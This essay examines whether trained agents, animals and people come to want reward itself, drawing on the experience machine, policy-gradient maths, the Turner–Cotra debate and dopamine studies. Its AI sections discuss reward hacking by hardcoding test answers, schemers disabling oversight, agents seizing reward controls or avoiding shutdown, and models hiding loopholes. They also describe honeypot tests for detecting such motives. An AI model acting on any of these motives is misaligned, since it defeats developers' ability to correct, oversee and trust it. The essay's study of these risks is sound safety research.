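Goals keep most of their content even when an agent compares them on a common scale of reward. Spurrett (2012), in *What is to be Done?*, points out that animals have to choose between actions that exclude one another, and so need some way to rank them. In one brain area that helps to direct a monkey's gaze, neurons respond differently to identical scenes depending on how much reward the monkey expects for looking at a particular place. The same activity reflects where the place is, how to look at it and what looking there is probably worth. A common scale of value is useful only if there are different things to compare.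 Prices let a shopper compare shoes with a train ticket, but she still wants the shoes or the ticket for what they are.

Ainslie's proposal is more unsettling for goals that people reward themselves for believing in. An art collector may treasure the belief that Matisse painted the picture on his wall, and such a belief can become a goal in itself without predicting any further reward. This looks like the deflationary argument's best case, since another belief might have rewarded him equally well. But Ainslie adds that a belief loses its power to reward, much as a currency loses value through inflation, unless it stands out from its rivals, for instance through a rare coincidence or an expert's word. If that's right, the collector's belief rewards him partly because he can't swap it for any other pleasant one.

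### Offering people the experience alone

We can test whether people want the reward or the thing that brings it by offering them the reward alone. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they lay connected to it. He expected people to refuse, and took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

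De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's offer by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and whether they would go back to reality. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, compared Nozick's offer with a choice made on behalf of Boris, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, added two pills, one that gives pleasant experiences and one that improves how a person functions. The table combines figures from The Chronicle of Higher Education, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* and the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024).

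| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, with no information about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay, when real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, when real life is as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Nozick's original offer (79 people) | 16% |
| Weijers | The machine for Boris (82 people) | about 55% |
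| Hindriks and Douven | Nozick's original offer | about 30% |
| Hindriks and Douven | The experience pill | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | The functioning pill | 89% |

Most people refuse Nozick's offer, as he predicted. But if they refused because they valued reality for its own sake, most should also want to leave a machine they were already in, and only about half of De Brigard's students did. De Brigard suggests that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this preference for things as they are **status quo bias**. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as another possible reason for refusing.

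De Brigard's groups were small. If he divided the students evenly, each version had 24, and the difference between 46% and 50% is a single student. Weijers's surveys give a better idea of how much the status quo matters. He moved from Nozick's offer to Boris's choice in stages. Removing distracting details raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and making the machine and reality equally familiar added another 12. By this measure, the status quo accounts for less than a third of the total change. Some people had also refused the original offer for a reason a hedonist would approve of. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 9% of those unwilling to plug in said, in effect, that coming out every two years, as Nozick's version required, would be depressing.

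Refusal is therefore weak evidence that people want more than the signal, because someone who wanted only pleasure might also refuse out of fear or habit. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) also reject the claim that nearly everyone refuses when the scenario is free of distractions, and the claim that valuing reality best explains refusal.

But status quo bias doesn't support hedonism either. Someone who wanted only pleasure should presumably leave the machine for a rich artist's life in Monaco, but half the students offered this choice stayed. They may have doubted that Monaco would be more pleasant. They may also have wanted to keep their friends and family, in which case equally enjoyable company wouldn't have replaced those particular people.

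People accepted the pills more readily than the experience machine. Hindriks thinks this fits Nozick's view, because the pills keep people more in contact with reality. But the pills also disrupt a person's life less, so the results fit status quo bias too.

Choosing the machine doesn't show that someone wants the reward signal alone, either. Nozick's machine offers the experience of writing a novel or making a friend, and people may choose it for what those experiences are about. A machine that produced only contentment would be more like an electrode in a rat's brain.

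All these surveys are evidence about what people want, but they don't show how people came to want it. For example, a woman who refuses the machine because she wants to raise her actual son may have come to want this by enjoying his company for years.

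## Do trained machines come to want their reward?

It is hard to reconstruct how a person came to want something, but engineers can at least read the rule by which reward changes a trained machine, because they wrote it. Many language models and robots learn by **policy-gradient methods**, which adjust the policy directly. The agent acts, the training program scores its actions, and those actions become more or less likely. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a simple example, REINFORCE, which makes actions with desirable outcomes more probable and actions with undesirable outcomes less so.

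### An update with two actions

Suppose the box containing the parcel robot's counter is unlocked. At each house the robot can put the parcel on the mat, which earns 1 point, or work the counter by hand, which earns 10. Its whole policy consists of two numbers, H(mat) and H(counter), known as preferences. In McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), preferences determine probabilities like this:

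π(mat) = exp(H(mat)) / [exp(H(mat)) + exp(H(counter))]

Here π(mat) is the probability of choosing the mat, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. After each attempt, the training program changes both preferences:

- H(action taken) goes up by α(R − B)(1 − π(action taken))
- H(other action) goes down by α(R − B)π(other action)

R is the reward, B is a baseline (usually the average reward so far), and α sets the step size. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses α = 1 and B = 0. Both preferences start at 0, and the robot happens to choose the mat three times.

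| After attempt | Reward | H(mat) | H(counter) | Chance of choosing the mat next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.77 | −0.77 | 82% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 87% |

This calculation leaves out the 10 points available at the counter because the program can only use rewards the robot has received. If the robot had tried the counter first, H(counter) would have risen to 5 and H(mat) would have fallen to −5. From then on, the robot would have chosen the counter more than 99.99% of the time.

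An action the robot has never tried can still become more likely when the alternative brings less reward than the baseline. Suppose the baseline is now 1 and the sensor fails on the fourth delivery, so the reward is 0. The chance of choosing the counter rises from 13% to 16%. It would rise by the same amount if working the counter brought no reward, so the increase isn't reinforcement for working the counter.

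The policy also doesn't contain the reward. The robot contains two preferences, and the score is part of the training program that changes them. After training, the firm could discard both the program and the counter, and the robot would choose the mat as often as before. *Physics of RL*, a post that models how reward-seeking might emerge, gives the extreme case of an agent that has memorised a table of good actions for every training environment. Such an agent would score highly without representing reward.

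A neural network complicates the first point because it calculates its preferences from what the agent perceives, using shared internal numbers called weights. Strengthening an action at one house therefore also strengthens it at houses the network represents similarly, so reward can affect what a robot does in places it has never been. How far this effect spreads depends on the network as well as the reward.

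### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner drew a general conclusion from this mechanism: "reward is not the optimization target". He was disputing a common assumption, which he also found in textbooks, that an agent trained to get reward will try to get it. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

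One of Turner's examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is presumably processing rubbish and bins, so the button press strengthens that processing. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward. But knowing this gives it no motive to press the button, because nothing in its history has strengthened actions taken to get the button pressed. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater", and then asking why the robot would want one.

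Turner argues that agents don't necessarily come to want reward just because training selects them for getting a lot of it. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

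Some learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that the guarantee depends on conditions that fail in the real world, such as trying every action often enough. An agent that tried everything would soon do something fatal. And an action that is never tried is never reinforced, so a person who never takes cocaine doesn't develop the habit, however rewarding the drug may be.

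He adds that a robot that already cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would make the robot care about pressing buttons. This is the most speculative part of his case, because it assumes that the robot has a goal, foresees how training would change it, and chooses accordingly. The update rule guarantees much less than that.

Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without giving the agent a model of the world to plan with. He thinks some people do want reward, and he expected that capable trained agents might have a weaker desire for it alongside others.

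### Does reward hacking refute him?

Language models have since learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. When people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong, he replied in 2025 that "reward hacking" covers two different things. Writing in the test answers is an unintended way of completing the task as specified, whereas his claim was about agents that pursue the reward signal itself. The cheating model resembles the parcel robot that puts a brick on the doormat, while Turner's claim was about the robot that goes for the counter.

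The distinction is real, and it is the same one that separates reward hacking from wireheading, but some cases are hard to classify. For example, a robot that lifts the mat and presses the sensor with its gripper is neither delivering anything nor touching the counter. The distinction also matters less to the customer than to the theorist, because a brick on the mat is useless to her whatever the robot was aiming at.

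Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that agents would acquire other goals before they knew what reward was, much as children love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about reward can occur early in that process and be strengthened like any others. For this and other reasons, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

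### A planner inside the policy

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen objects that Turner's conclusion can fail even when restricted to model-free methods, because a training method without a planner can still produce a policy that plans.

His example uses two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards are then swapped, it keeps pulling left, and further training corrects it only slowly. A network that has a memory, receives its recent rewards as an input, and trains on rewards that keep swapping can still adapt after training ends and its weights are fixed. When the rewards swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets nothing, and switches. The training method had no model of the levers, but the network it produced acts as if it were estimating which lever gives the reward and choosing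 accordingly.

Gwern's example of an agent that learns to aim at reward requires a network with enough capacity and memory, some input that reveals the reward, and tasks in which the rewarding action keeps changing. Under these conditions, Turner can't infer from the training method alone that the agent doesn't aim at reward. The example gives no reason to think an agent aims at reward when these conditions aren't met.

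An agent can also use rewards as information without wanting them. As Gwern notes, a designer could replace the trained network with a simple rule that switches levers after a run of failures. The rule would behave much like the network, yet it would be odd to say that it wants reward. To find out whether the network does, we would have to know what it would do if it could reach the machinery that delivers the reward.

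### Planning to get reward

Other agents can plan from the start because their designers build planning in. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and favours the moves with the best predicted result. The result is the reward, so AlphaZero aims at reward in a fairly straightforward sense. But its search covers only positions on the board, where it can get the reward only by winning. The difference between wanting reward and wanting to win would matter only if its plans could include interfering with the scoring.

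In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined ideal agents with a "delusion box" that lets them alter their own inputs. They concluded that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself reward, and that an agent with some other goal would use it too if the goal was defined by what the agent observes rather than by what is actually true.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) asked how an agent could arrive at this from experience. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

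- Its reward is the number on the box.
- Its reward is the number in front of the camera.

The agent can test them by holding up a card with a 1 on it. If the second hypothesis is right, the card works, and from then on the agent does best by keeping the card in place and stopping anyone from removing it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try this, with catastrophic results if people got in the way.

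The argument holds only if the agent chooses its actions by expected reward, thinks of both hypotheses, has no strong bias towards the first, and loses little reward by running the experiment. The agent must also have enough options to take control of its reward and outwit the people who try to stop it. A designer might block the argument at its first step by making the agent judge the card trick by its present reward function.

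Turner accepts that an ideal reward-maximiser would behave like this, but doubts that training produces one. The main question is therefore what kind of agent training does produce. A proof about ideal agents can't settle that, just as Alice couldn't use the theorems about her reward function to find out what Bob had learned.

### Knowing that training is under way

Ajeya Cotra (2022) gave a reason why training might produce reward-seekers after all. Her argument concerns a model that knows people are training it and knows roughly what they reward. Human graders make mistakes, and when they do, a model that does what they will reward scores better than one that does what they really want, so training favours the first. Cotra calls doing what will be rewarded "playing the training game". Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguished models that play the game because they want the reward from models that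 play it to keep training from changing some other goal before they can act on it.

Suppose a grader misjudges 2 answers in every 100. A model that always gives the correct answer scores 98, and one that correctly predicts the grader's mistakes and answers to match them scores 100. Each time the grader makes a mistake, training can make the first model more like the second.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo 2025) presents this as the main argument for expecting reward-seekers. Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, and had to decide what goals its AI systems would have. He lists several reasons the argument might fail. The grading may be accurate enough that the two models never diverge, or they may diverge so rarely that training ends before it matters. Something else may correlate with reward just as reliably and be easier to learn.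 And in situations unlike any in training, past rewards no longer determine what the system does, so it may extend its habits in ways unrelated to reward.

People are also a counterexample of sorts, because most of them learn partly from reward without becoming obsessed with their own reinforcement, though Kokotajlo makes exceptions for some drug addicts and committed egoists. But most people don't know much about how their brains reinforce them, and infants certainly don't, whereas a language model may know a good deal about its training from the beginning.

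*Physics of RL* turns part of this dispute into a toy model. In each training environment, an agent's average reward is

p × (reward when it reasons about the grader) + (1 − p) × (reward when it doesn't)

where p is the share of attempts in which it reasons about the grader. Suppose p is 1%, reasoning about the grader earns 0.8, and ordinary problem-solving earns 0.4. The average is then 0.404. Reasoning about the grader earns twice as much, but it occurs so rarely that training has few chances to strengthen it. Meanwhile the agent gets plenty of practice at ordinary problem-solving. If that reaches 0.8 first, there is no advantage left for training to reinforce.

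Training in a variety of environments changes the outcome. If skill at one task helps little with the next, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them, each new environment strengthens that habit more than any particular skill. In the model, reward-seeking therefore becomes dominant once there are enough environments, and the rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes.

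The model assumes the initial advantage and the better transfer, and its results depend heavily on them. The post warns against taking the details seriously. A skill can also transfer between tasks without being reward-seeking, as arithmetic does. Still, the model explains how Turner and Cotra could each be right about different training runs. A robot that learns one chore has little reason to think about its grader, but a language model that practises thousands of unrelated tasks may have more.

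### Desires that reward edits

Steven Byrnes reaches a conclusion like Turner's for agents that do plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he considers agents built roughly as he thinks human brains are, with a learned model of the world and learned estimates of how rewarding the things in that model are. Such an agent can't use its reward function to evaluate a plan in advance, so it has to rely on what it has learned to find desirable, which could be anything in its model of the world.

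Byrnes describes this as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon knows nothing about the world and only compares how much the agent desires what is happening with how much reward arrives. This comparison is another form of the reward prediction error. If the agent has 10 points of desire for a situation that brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the agent's desire for whatever the agent is thinking about. The agent and demon together tend to maximise reward, but the agent itself pursues food, friendship or whatever else the demon has made desirable.

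An agent that understands its own workings could come to desire the reward signal itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He expects the weak one, partly because of the order in which an agent learns things. A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. By then her desire for candy already predicts it accurately, so there is no prediction error to make her desire the signals too. Similarly, a rat that has already learned that a light predicts food fails to learn that a sound presented with the light also predicts it.

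At least for agents of this kind, the first desire that predicts the reward well tends to persist, which gives an answer to the question of determination. But if candy stopped being rewarding, the errors would return and the demon would reduce the desire. In this respect the account resembles Garson's reinforcement hedonism, with reward in place of pleasure.

The demon gives credit to whatever the agent is thinking about when an unexpected reward arrives. If a language model is often thinking about its grader at that moment, the account would predict reward-seeking, because the same mechanism should make the model care about graders.

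An agent that foresees changes to its desires may try to prevent them. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brain gradually reversed his preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. An agent that knew about its demon could feel the same way about its strongest desires, so Byrnes expects it to try to disable the demon by default, unless the demon has also made it value being edited. Such an agent might seize control of its reward button to stop anyone from changing its desires, even if it didn't want any reward.

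### The rival hypotheses

Both sides of this debate think a trained system could have goals other than reward or the one its designer intended. Kokotajlo lists six kinds of goal that might drive Agent-3, a fictional AI system in *AI 2027* that can do the work of a human research engineer. He and two co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated the probability that a given kind would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. The figures add up to more than 100% because a system can have several goals.

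| What the system pursues | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals its developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers meant, even where they wrote something else | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or whatever would have earned it in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies that went with reward in training, or things useful for most goals, such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
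| Something else, such as a role absorbed from science fiction or a moral view it reasoned its way to | 50% | 90% | 50% |

These are guesses from April 2025 about an imaginary system, so the disagreement is more informative than the averages. Three people who had worked on the same scenario gave estimates for reward that differed by a factor of ten. Kokotajlo also points out that the intended goal is itself a good proxy for reward, which is a difficulty for the proxy hypothesis. Anyone who expects a system to learn a different proxy has to explain why that proxy would be easier to learn.

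All three gave at least 80% to a mixture in which the system pursues one goal in some circumstances and another elsewhere. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that maximises profit until a disaster strikes nearby, then stops everything else to help. If the company were weighing profit against disaster relief, it would have been donating all along. A tester who observed it only in ordinary times would never learn about the second goal.

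*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, so all three parcel robots' goals would belong to it. The paper assumes that the agent learns some goal from this set, then proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it has the choice. If the assumption holds, we can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing which goal it has. But we still couldn't tell from this what the agent would do after avoiding shutdown.

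Alex Mallen and colleagues narrow the list by asking which motivations would survive training. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds that could all produce the behaviour that training most favours:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or influence over what the system does after training, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** want something else in the long term, and behave well in training because that gives them influence later.
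- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives that happen to suit the training tasks, such as flattering users and writing in test answers.

All three would cheat in training whenever cheating increased their reward. After training, a schemer might try to disable human oversight, while a kludge would probably have no plan that ambitious. So a developer who sees a model cheat can't tell from that alone how much to worry.

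Mallen warns that this analysis leaves out the effects of reflection, which may turn out to be the main source of AI motivations. It also leaves out what AI systems might learn from each other while in use, much as culture shapes people in ways their evolution doesn't explain.

### Which reward?

Two agents that both want reward can still have different goals. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* distinguishes agents that want reward for the current training episode (the stretch of actions that share a reward) from agents that want it for a larger self, such as every copy of the same model.

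Suppose a model cheats on a task, and in a separate episode the trainers reward it for honestly reporting what it did. A model that cares only about the current episode will confess to get the reward. A model that cares about reward for all its copies may keep quiet so that the developers don't close the loophole. The post gives tentative odds for near-future models that want reward for its own sake: 55% that they want it for the current episode, 25% that they want it more widely and protect that goal during training, and 20% that they want it more widely but don't protect that goal.

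The content of a goal still matters when agents want reward. Two agents that both want reward can act in opposite ways if one wants it for this episode and the other wants it for all its copies. The deflationary argument leaves out this difference by treating the signal as the one thing that all these agents want.

### What would tell them apart

A tester could distinguish between several of the hypotheses by separating reward from the things that accompanied it in training. Kokotajlo suggests a honeypot, a situation in which the system really would get reward for plainly violating its written instructions. A tester could also separate a suspected proxy from both the reward and the intended goal, as when the firm moved the doormat. A third test would give the system control over its own reward in a sealed environment, with an honest promise that nobody will interfere.

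| The system wants | Reward for breaking the rules | Proxy separated from reward and intended goal | Control over its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Refuses | Ignores the proxy | Leaves the reward alone |
| Reward for this episode | Breaks the rules | Follows the reward | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| A proxy | Depends on whether this serves the proxy | Follows the proxy | Leaves the reward alone, unless changing it serves the proxy |
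| A long-term goal of its own | Does whatever keeps it in use | Does whatever keeps it in use | Probably behaves well, in case its developers are watching |

The entries assume that the system understands and believes the offer. A reward-seeker that expects the developers to punish it afterwards might refuse to break the rules, and would then look like a system with the intended goal. Seizing the reward controls is also ambiguous, since an agent like the one Byrnes describes might do it to protect its other desires. The tester would have to see whether the system then turns the reward up or only stops the updates.

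A model's written reasoning is only limited evidence of whether it wants reward. Turner notes that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might have any of several motives. For example, it could want the reward itself, or it could be using the reward as a clue to what the user wants. A tester can distinguish these two by telling the model that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, then seeing which one the model follows.

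Developers can also ruin these tests by training on them. If they penalise a reward-seeker each time it accepts an offer of reward, it may stop wanting reward, or it may only learn that such offers are traps.

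## Animal experiments on dopamine

Some tests that are hard to run on a language model are routine with rats, mice and monkeys. Experimenters can give an animal the reward signal without the food, replace the food with something it likes just as much, or spoil the food after training and see whether the animal still works for it.

### Working for the signal alone

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats kept returning to the part of an enclosure where they had received a small electric current through an electrode deep in the brain. The rats also learned to press a lever that switched the current on. The effect is strongest in the lateral hypothalamus, where later experimenters got several thousand presses an hour. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and put up with stronger shocks for the current than for food. When experimenters made both food and current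 available for only a limited time each day, rats went without food to the point of starvation.

Electrical stimulation of the brain may not satiate a rat the way food does. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed a lever for stimulation until they collapsed from exhaustion. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down sharply after four to eight hours, so the effect depends a good deal on the electrode's location.

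These rats resemble the parcel robot that stands at its counter and delivers nothing. But an electrode excites whatever lies near its tip, and at the most effective sites the current seems to reach dopamine neurons only indirectly, through other cells. Optogenetics is more selective. Researchers give one type of neuron a gene for a light-sensitive channel, then make those neurons fire by shining light through an implanted fibre. Ilana Witten and colleagues used this method in 2011 to show that rats will repeatedly poke their noses into a port when the only reward is activity in their own dopamine neurons.

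*Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) describes a similar experiment in which a macaque chose between two pictures. Both predicted the same juice, but one also brought light to the dopamine neurons through an optical fibre. The monkey learned to choose that picture. When the experimenters put the fibre in the other half of the brain, where the neurons had no light-sensitive channel, the monkey chose the two pictures about equally often.

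Artificially triggered dopamine bursts can also cause learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment, in which rats normally learn nothing about the second cue, but made the rats' dopamine neurons fire just as the expected food arrived. These rats did learn about the second cue. The stimulation worked like a positive prediction error, although the food was no better than before.

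These experiments don't establish that an animal wants the dopamine burst. Each point made the parcel robot more likely to choose the mat, even though the robot didn't represent points, and a rat's lever press might grow stronger in the same way.

Samuel Millard, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues studied this in 2024 with a test of what cues bring to mind. If a tone has always preceded a certain food, playing it later makes a rat press harder on a lever that earns that food, and less so on a lever that earns a different food. The tone has this selective effect only if the rat represents the particular food the tone predicts. Millard and colleagues replaced the food with dopamine stimulation at two frequencies.

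| | 20 pulses per second | 50 pulses per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every response brings stimulation | Rats respond | Rats respond |
| Only some responses bring stimulation | Rats do not keep it up | Rats keep responding |
| A cue has preceded the stimulation | The cue gains no motivating power | The cue motivates rats to seek the stimulation as a specific reward |

They traced the difference to how fast the neurons fired rather than to the total number of impulses. According to Alikaya and colleagues, natural bursts briefly reach 20 to 30 impulses per second, so the lower frequency is closer to natural firing. This suggests that rats could learn from a signal of roughly natural strength without pursuing it for its own sake, and that it became a goal much like food only when it was unnaturally strong. The rats might still have wanted the weaker stimulation too faintly for the tests to detect,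 but the old electrode experiments look like poor evidence that a rat eats for the sake of its dopamine.

### The evidence for a pure value signal

The deflationary argument is more plausible if dopamine only signals how good things are. Most of the evidence for this comes from recordings of single neurons in awake monkeys. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports that 75–80% of dopamine neurons fire in a burst when unexpected food or drink arrives. The burst starts within 0.1 seconds and lasts less than 0.2 seconds.

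One set of experiments used delay to separate how much a drink is worth to a monkey from how big it is. The experimenters offered monkeys choices between a smaller drink soon and a larger one later, and calculated from these choices that a drink lost about 25% of its value if it came after 4 seconds instead of 2, 50% after 8 seconds and 75% after 16. The dopamine response to a picture that signaled the drink also shrank with the delay, as it did when a picture signaled a smaller drink.

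Alikaya and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys chose between safe and risky amounts of juice. Experimenters used these choices to draw a curve of how much each amount was worth to the animal. They then gave the monkeys unexpected drinks of 0.1 to 1.2 millilitres while recording from 17 dopamine neurons, and the size of the neurons' bursts followed the curve. When monkeys preferred one kind of drink to the same quantity of another, the bursts followed that preference too.

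But the burst when a drink arrives is a poor measure of how much arrives. Suppose one picture means an equal chance of 0 or 0.05 ml of juice and another means an equal chance of 0 or 0.5 ml. Schultz reports that the neurons respond to the error divided by the standard deviation of the possible amounts:

- Small drinks: (0.05 − 0.025) ÷ 0.025 = 1
- Large drinks: (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = 1

Getting the larger amount produces the same dopamine burst in both cases, although one drink is ten times the size of the other. An animal that chose drinks by the burst at delivery would have no reason to prefer the bigger one. To prefer it, the animal would have to rely on the earlier burst, when the picture appears, which grows with the expected amount.

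In one experiment Schultz reviews, only 14% of dopamine neurons responded to unpleasant things such as puffs of air, which is evidence against the idea that these neurons respond to anything important. Pictures that signaled an air puff excited 65% of the neurons when other pictures in the same session signaled juice, but the same pictures excited only 11% when sounds signaled the juice instead. Schultz suspects that the neurons were responding to the pictures' resemblance to the juice pictures before the monkey had identified what it was seeing. If the experimenters had used only pictures, they might have concluded that most dopamine neurons signal danger.

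Some dopamine responses also draw on knowledge of how a task works. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) describes monkeys that learned that the experimenters kept swapping which of two stimuli led to a reward. After one trial revealed a swap, the dopamine response to the other stimulus changed before the monkey had seen what that stimulus now led to. At the time, Schultz saw no evidence that dopamine helps an animal acquire such knowledge.

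### Same value, different reward

In 2017, Yuji Takahashi and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons respond when a reward changes but its value stays the same. They trained rats to work for chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked about equally. Dopamine neurons that responded in the usual way to better or worse rewards also responded when the experimenters switched the flavour without warning.

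Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed in 2018 that dopamine reports errors about sensory features as well as value. For each feature j, such as chocolate flavour, the formula looks like the familiar one:

δⱼ = fⱼ + γMⱼ(s′) − Mⱼ(s)

Here fⱼ is how much of the feature the animal meets now, and M is how much of it the animal expects from then on. For a rat that expects chocolate and gets vanilla, with nothing to follow:

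| | Expected | Received | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Vanilla | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A signal that tracks only value should therefore not respond. The two flavour errors also cancel out if neurons add them up. But dopamine neurons fire only about 3 to 5 times a second at rest, according to Schultz, so they can speed up much more than they can slow down. A surplus and a shortfall of the same size could then produce a net burst of firing.

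A burst of this kind would signal to the rest of the brain that something was different without specifying what. In 2019, Thomas Stalnaker and colleagues analysed the pattern of activity across a group of rat dopamine neurons and could work out from it which flavour the rat had wrongly predicted. This is hard to explain if every neuron broadcasts the same number. However, the rest of the brain may not use the information that an analyst can read from these neurons.

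In 2017, Sharpe and colleagues went beyond recording dopamine and tested whether it can teach a rat that one neutral event leads to another. The events, labelled A, C and X, were sounds or lights.

| Stage | What the rat experienced |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, then X |
| 2 | A and C together, then X, with dopamine stimulation as X began |
| 3 | X, then sugar pellets |
| Test | C alone |

Without the stimulation, rats learned little about C because A already predicted X. Rats that received the stimulation looked for food when C came on, although C had never appeared with food. Silencing dopamine neurons between two neutral events prevented rats from learning the connection between them.

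The rats responded less to C after the experimenters made the pellets unappealing. This suggests that they had learned a chain from C to X to a particular food, rather than that the stimulation had simply made C attractive, as a defender of the value reading could argue. In three more experiments, published in 2020, Sharpe and colleagues found that cues followed by dopamine stimulation became linked to later events without gaining value of their own.

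This fits poorly with the macaque result, in which stimulation seemed to make a picture more valuable. But the picture also predicted juice, so the stimulation may have strengthened what the monkey learned about the juice. Dopamine's effect also depends on where it is released. In rats, dopamine released in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, helps link a cue to the identifying features of the reward it predicts. It doesn't make the cue attractive in general or act as a reward itself.

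### Disputes about what the signal teaches

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the prediction-error theory itself in 2022. In their account, an animal doesn't mainly predict forwards from cues. When something important happens, it looks back for the cause, by comparing how often a cue came before the event with how often the cue occurs anyway:

contingency = P(cue before reward) − P(cue at any time)

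If a bell precedes 90% of rewards but is present at only 10% of other moments, it scores about 0.8 and looks like a cause. A lamp that is always on scores 0. According to Jeong and colleagues, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

Researchers tested in mice whether dopamine signals prediction errors, as the standard account holds, or causes. In one experiment, drops of sugar water arrived at random. On the standard account, the dopamine response to each drop should stay the same or shrink as a mouse comes to expect sugar in that setting, but the response grew with experience. The researchers took this and other results as evidence that dopamine signals causes rather than prediction errors.

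Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied with an experiment published in 2025. They first taught mice that a smell predicted water, then gave extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original smell, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second smell signaled the extra water, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. Jeong's theory does not easily explain this difference, because the original smell preceded a smaller share of the rewards in both cases.

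A temporal-difference model could reproduce both results, but only if it represented the waiting time between trials in a suitable way. This success is also a weakness, because a model can fit many findings after the fact if researchers have enough freedom to choose how it represents the situation. The two theories disagree about how animals learn what leads to reward, and neither requires the animal to want dopamine.

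Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues (2025) studied mice that heard a sound and went left or right depending on its pitch. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the back of a structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine, tracked how unexpected the movement was given the sound, rather than reward. This **action prediction error** strengthened the link between the sound and whatever the mouse did after it.

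Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, had proposed a similar signal in a model of habits. A simple version is

action error = 1 − (how strongly the habit already favours the action taken)

When a mouse goes left at a high note and its habit of doing so is very weak, say 0.1, the error is 0.9 and the habit grows quickly. Once the habit reaches 0.95, the error is only 0.05. This signal would strengthen a bad habit as readily as a good one, because it contains no information about whether going left was rewarded. In both Bogacz's model and Greenstreet's, another system must first find the rewarding action, which the action signal then makes automatic.

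Researchers have continued to find new dopamine signals. Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior* describes a 2026 study in which dopamine in the striatum of mice rose as they moved towards a goal and fell as they moved away, separately from its response to value. The researchers don't yet know whether mice need this signal to learn or to steer. Because there are several dopamine signals, someone who claims that animals act only for "the dopamine signal" would need to specify which one.

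### Spoiling the reward

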